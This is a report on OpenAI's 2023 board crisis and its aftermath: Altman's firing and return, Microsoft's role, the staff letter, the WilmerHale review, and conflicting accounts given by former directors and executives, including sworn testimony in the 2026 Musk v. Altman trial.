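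Sutskever testified that, during the weekend after the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent, and that she put it "even more directly than that". OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Sutskever agreed. He said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me".

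His account is first-hand and was given under oath, though he was recalling the gist of the remark two years later. Toner complained publicly in December 2023 about the pressure on her. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported her saying that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic. The remark attributed to her is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, because a charity can in principle serve its purpose by closing a business. But she was speaking to executives who were trying to save that business, and the remark gave them little reason to think that the threat of collapse would move the board.

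### Microsoft, the share sale and the letter

Microsoft made the threat of collapse credible. Within 24 hours of the firing, it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and large numbers of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. After the board chose Shear, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Microsoft also offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

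Nadella described the offer as defensive. He testified that he feared Altman and Brockman would start a competitor, and wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other". According to California Insider, he also said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". The offer had the opposite effect, because it gave those employees somewhere to go together. Without it, people who resigned would have had to find new jobs or wait for Altman to raise money and get computing power for a new company.

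Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The directors could not make anyone work for Altman's replacement. If most of the staff followed him to Microsoft, the board would control a company with few employees. Keeping Altman out would then do little to restrain him, because the same researchers would be building the same technology at Microsoft, where the charter did not apply.

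It would also have been expensive for Microsoft. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella, Lightcap estimated that paying OpenAI's employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares.

OpenAI's employees had a more immediate financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The Information reported at the time that the firing had put the sale in doubt, and Thrive was among the investors pressing for Altman's return. It is unclear from the sale alone how many employees were motivated by the money.

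On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote that the way the directors had fired Altman and removed Brockman had "undermined our mission and company". They also complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her.

Signature counts vary because people kept signing. Axios counted 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%, while Field reports more than 750 "within days". The often-repeated figure of more than 700 is consistent with both.

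Murati's name came first on the letter. Altman knew about the letter before the board received it, since he had texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it. She told him that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". The texts show that Altman had some say in the letter's timing, but not that he wrote it or pressured anyone to sign.

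### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever also signed the letter, threatening to quit unless the board he sat on resigned. He said publicly on Monday that he "deeply regrets" his part in the board's actions, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

He said in his deposition that he withdrew his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", in the extract Heath published. He gave the same reason at trial and added that "it was a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. He told the jury he felt he had put his life into OpenAI. But he did not say he had been wrong about Altman, and repeated in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal".

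Musk's lawyer raised Sutskever's equity as another possible motive. Heath inferred from the gap between Lightcap's two figures that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested equity when the board fired Altman, and a collapse of the company could have wiped out much of it. Asked whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been concerned about losing his equity, Sutskever said, "I was not concerned." His lawyer stopped him from saying what he had thought it was worth.

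At trial he valued the stake at about $7 billion. By then OpenAI's value had risen almost tenfold, from $86 billion to about $850 billion, so an untouched $4 billion stake should have grown much more. He may have sold shares, new share issues may have diluted his stake, or Lightcap's round numbers may have overstated its original value.

Sutskever's equity was worth enough to matter to almost anyone, whatever the exact sum, but he had put it at risk by voting to fire Altman. His answer about the Saturday is plausible because he testified that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plans. The answer does not cover Monday, when he signed the letter. By then, he had to take the same action to save OpenAI as to save his investment, so his change of side cannot show which he cared about more.

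The outside directors still had a majority after Sutskever defected. With Altman and Brockman gone, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the board's four votes. They could have kept Shear as interim CEO and even removed Sutskever from the board.

The directors had lost internal support for their decision. Sutskever and Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and both had now signed a letter demanding his return. Early on Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that she was "close to having the board resign". Scott asked if it was for real this time. "It seems so," she wrote. "Ilya signed our petition." She also asked Nadella for a public statement of support, to avoid losing researchers to Musk or to Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory.

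### The settlement

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and by the next day Altman was chief executive again, replacing Shear, who had held the job for about two days. Bret Taylor, whom the old board had considered as a director, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to their board seats, and Altman agreed to an inquiry into his conduct.

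The outside directors could get these concessions because their votes were still needed to elect the new directors, which Altman could not do himself. He had wanted everyone who voted against him to leave, but D'Angelo kept his seat, and for the time being Altman had no vote on the board that supervised him.

The directors who fired Altman did not get a new board that all of them trusted. McCauley testified that she had doubts about Taylor's ability to make disinterested decisions about Altman, who had proposed him as a director before the firing. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

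Microsoft also tried to influence the choice of directors. WIRED reported that Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, although he called their input suggestions. Of the 14, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, eventually joined the board.

Sue Desmond-Hellmann joined the board in March 2024 with Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman regained his seat at the same time, after the WilmerHale review ended.

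In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, replacing the capped-profit subsidiary with a company whose investors hold ordinary shares with uncapped returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove that company's directors. But Schizer's testimony implies that a simple majority of the nonprofit board can no longer fire the chief executive, which is how four directors removed Altman in 2023.

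## What have those involved said since, and where do they disagree?

Altman and Taylor gave their versions first, in letters to staff that OpenAI published at the end of November 2023. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and thanked McCauley and Toner for putting "a huge amount of effort" into the settlement. He did not discuss why the board had fired him.

Altman also thanked Taylor and Summers, who were about to oversee the inquiry into his conduct, and said they had "put their lives on hold" during the crisis to support the mission.

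### Toner's first interview

Toner spoke to the Wall Street Journal in early December. According to Robison, Toner said the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of AI safety. She would not describe any specific incident.

Toner said that a company lawyer, whom she did not name, told her the firing might cause OpenAI to collapse. The lawyer also told her that if she did not resign immediately, she would be in breach of her fiduciary duties, the legal duties that directors owe to the organisation they govern. Toner called this an intimidation tactic.

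Only her side of that conversation is public. The charity pursued its purpose mainly through the subsidiary, so a lawyer could have meant the warning sincerely.

Toner told the Journal that even the destruction of OpenAI might "align with the mission". Sutskever later testified that she had said much the same to executives during the crisis. The interview makes his recollection more credible, since she defended the same position publicly within three weeks.

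### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and interviewed several law firms. On 8 December 2023 they hired WilmerHale, whose partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. In March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings. The lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined management and governance problems raised with the old board, and others they found themselves.

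WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman led to the firing, and that the board's statement of 17 November accurately gave the directors' reasons. It found that the directors expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. It also found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

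The best-known finding is that the board "acted within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so the directors were free to fire him or keep him. The summary does not state whether firing him was wise or whether he had misled anyone. The board could have accurately reported that it thought he was dishonest and still have been wrong about him.

Taylor was a little more generous to his predecessors when he spoke to reporters. He said the review had concluded that they "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The published summary does not use that phrase.

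WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's later testimony, in which three of the six incidents that influenced her were about safety reviews. The two accounts are compatible if she objected to what Altman had told colleagues and directors about those reviews, not to the models themselves. But a director who cannot find out whether a safety review took place has reason to worry about safety as well as trust, so the finding does not rule out every kind of safety concern.

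Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that WilmerHale never produced a written report. OODA Loop had written in 2024 that the lawyers "submitted their report", but OpenAI's announcement fits the New Yorker's version better, since it describes the lawyers briefing the committee several times and the committee releasing a summary. If nothing longer exists, outsiders have only a few paragraphs from the committee that hired the lawyers, and cannot check them against the evidence.

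The former directors disagreed about the committee. Sutskever did not share McCauley's doubts about Taylor's independence. But he testified that he had been "too removed" to assess the integrity of the investigation, although the lawyers had interviewed him.

Taylor and Summers have pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that Altman chose the people who would judge him, though the old directors asked while nearly all the staff were threatening to leave.

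D'Angelo's position is the least clear. After the review, Taylor announced, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." D'Angelo was then one of three directors, so unless Taylor was speaking only for himself and Summers, D'Angelo had endorsed Altman after voting to fire him. He seems not to have said publicly whether he changed his mind, or why.

### The argument over self-governance

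In an op-ed in The Economist on 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley stood by the firing but argued mainly that governments had to regulate the AI industry. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, yet its board had failed to hold its chief executive to account. They concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner).

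Former board members thought events since their departure supported them. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they cited Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control highly capable AI, had resigned that month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

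Money certainly worked against the directors, but they also lost because they would not explain themselves and had not secured Murati's support. This is only one case, and a different board might have avoided both mistakes. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam took a similar view, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*. He thought the directors meant well but made a wrong, though not unreasonable, decision, and that they owed everyone affected a clear explanation.

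This criticism weakens the op-ed less than it might seem to. Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance could not *reliably* withstand profit incentives, and a safeguard that works only when a handful of unpaid, part-time directors avoid serious mistakes is not reliable.

### Why the staff wanted Altman back

Two days after the op-ed, the podcast The TED AI Show released an interview in which Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She also said that in October 2023 two executives had told the directors that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI and that giving him feedback was pointless. They had used the phrase "psychological abuse". Toner said both had since tried to play down what they told the directors. She did not name them, but the description fits Sutskever and Murati.

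The interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, asked why most of the staff had then supported Altman. Toner answered that people inside the company had heard very early on that either Altman would return at once, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. She said this had always been a false choice, and the eventual settlement was neither. But she understood why it persuaded employees. Some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, and others loved their teams or cared about their work.

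She also thought reporters had paid too little attention to employees' fear of Altman. She said that employees had seen him retaliate against people who criticised him, and that some had experienced it themselves. Once colleagues began calling for his return, she said, anyone who opposed it had to consider what would happen to them if he came back.

This is hard to test, because the 97% signature rate alone doesn't show how many employees signed out of loyalty and how many out of fear. In a section of his memo, Sutskever did allege "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback to Altman, but he never spoke to the human resources executive involved.

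Hetzner describes another source of pressure, which Vox had revealed earlier that month. Departing employees had signed agreements under which they could lose their vested equity if they disparaged OpenAI. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. The agreements help explain why former employees kept quiet, but do little to explain why current employees signed a letter.

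The sworn evidence better supports Toner's point about the threat of collapse. Sutskever and Murati both had serious complaints about Altman but testified that they backed his return to save the company. Neither is reported to have said they signed the letter out of fear of him. But they were among the most powerful people in the company, so junior researchers may have had different reasons for signing.

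Finally, Toner said that Altman had a history of such trouble. She said that Y Combinator had fired him, and that managers at Loopt, his first start-up, had twice asked its board to fire him. She relied on press reports for both claims. Paul Graham replied that Y Combinator had not wanted Altman to leave, but had needed him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought "forced to choose" was a fairer description than "fired".

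### The new board's reply

Taylor said in a statement to the podcast that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited WilmerHale's finding on safety and noted that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

He and Summers answered at greater length in The Economist on 30 May. They did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about what had happened. They wrote that their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review, and that they had carefully considered the "ample input" both women gave it. The review, they said, had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman.

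They then said that, in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues and consistently collegial with his management team". They largely agreed with their critics on policy. The Star reports that they accepted the need for effective regulation of AI and said OpenAI had been discussing it with governments.

Mowshowitz noticed that Taylor's statement to the podcast did not deny any of Toner's specific allegations. It listed things that had not motivated the board, such as OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, but left out what Altman told the directors, which was Toner's complaint. The praise in The Economist for Altman's conduct towards the new directors is also weak evidence about how he had treated the old board, because he had every reason to be open with people who had just overseen an investigation of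 him.

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post argued the opposite, saying that Toner and McCauley had published no proof of outright lies and that WilmerHale would surely have called removal necessary if it had found any. The inference about WilmerHale is uncertain because the summary never explains what conduct would "mandate" removal. But the reader was right that in May 2024 the public had little except the two women's word, though Musk v. Altman later produced more evidence.

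### What they said under oath

In his lawsuit, which was not about the firing, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of unjust enrichment and of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had misused what he and others gave to a charity. He asked for up to $150 billion to go to the nonprofit, according to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

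The firing mattered in the Musk v. Altman trial because so much depended on which founder the jurors trusted. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

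Both sides in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had reasons to steer the witnesses. Musk's lawyers wanted the old directors to look like responsible people who had caught a dishonest executive, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted them to look careless. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyers asked where Toner and McCauley had lived and how often they came to meetings.

Toner spoke of a pattern, while McCauley sorted the board's reasons into "buckets of concerns", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026): Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the complaints of senior leaders. She said his behaviour led to "repeated crisis events". The board was also hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that the jury heard the fuller phrase "toxic culture of lying".

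In this last accusation, McCauley was describing what others had told the board. Under cross-examination, Altman denied fostering such a culture, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

McCauley also testified that, after the firing, directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." She did not hear the calls herself, but if the reports were accurate, the two men helped shape how the staff understood the crisis, which would support part of what Toner had said on the podcast.

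Murati and Sutskever are harder to place on either side. Murati criticised both Altman and the board under oath. In June 2026, after the trial, she said the company would probably have fallen apart without Altman's return.

Sutskever likewise stood by his criticism of Altman and faulted how the board had acted on it. He blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked what it had been inexperienced in, he answered, "In board matters." He had been a director for at least four years himself, so the criticism applies to him too.

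He also seemed to have lowered his expectations of anyone in Altman's position. He said whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at handling power, and he thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. He said choosing the person in charge will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".

Altman's comments on the board's power have varied. In a podcast interview before the trial, he said the directors could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt returned to the subject in court, Altman said the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

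His courtroom version is formally correct and makes it sound as if the board was exercising its powers throughout. His earlier version is closer to what the directors experienced and to the op-ed's argument. Brockman has simply condemned the firing.

Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, gave the directors some support in principle. He testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 by the time he testified, and his opinion again rested on assumed facts.

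On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors had been right to fire him.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Taylor, the WilmerHale summary and the old directors who have explained their decision all attribute the firing to a loss of trust in Altman. Few people dispute that the board had the legal power to fire him, or that it failed to foresee the reaction.

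Those involved disagree about whether the board was right to distrust Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have all accused him of lying, and Murati has testified that one of his statements was false. Altman says he is honest and regrets misunderstandings. Taylor and Summers have vouched only for his conduct since his return.

Accounts also differ on how carefully the directors acted. Toner told the podcast that they had discussed the matter "very intensively" for several weeks and been "very deliberate" about whom they told. Sutskever and WilmerHale both described a hurried process. They may be talking about different things, since the directors could have spent weeks deciding whether to fire Altman and very little time checking the evidence or preparing for what would follow. Toner said the directors kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them,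 which explains why they did not consult more widely but not why they stayed silent after firing him.

At the time of the trial, Altman and Brockman were still running OpenAI, and D'Angelo was running Quora. Sutskever had left OpenAI to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. Toner was still at CSET, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and AI educator.
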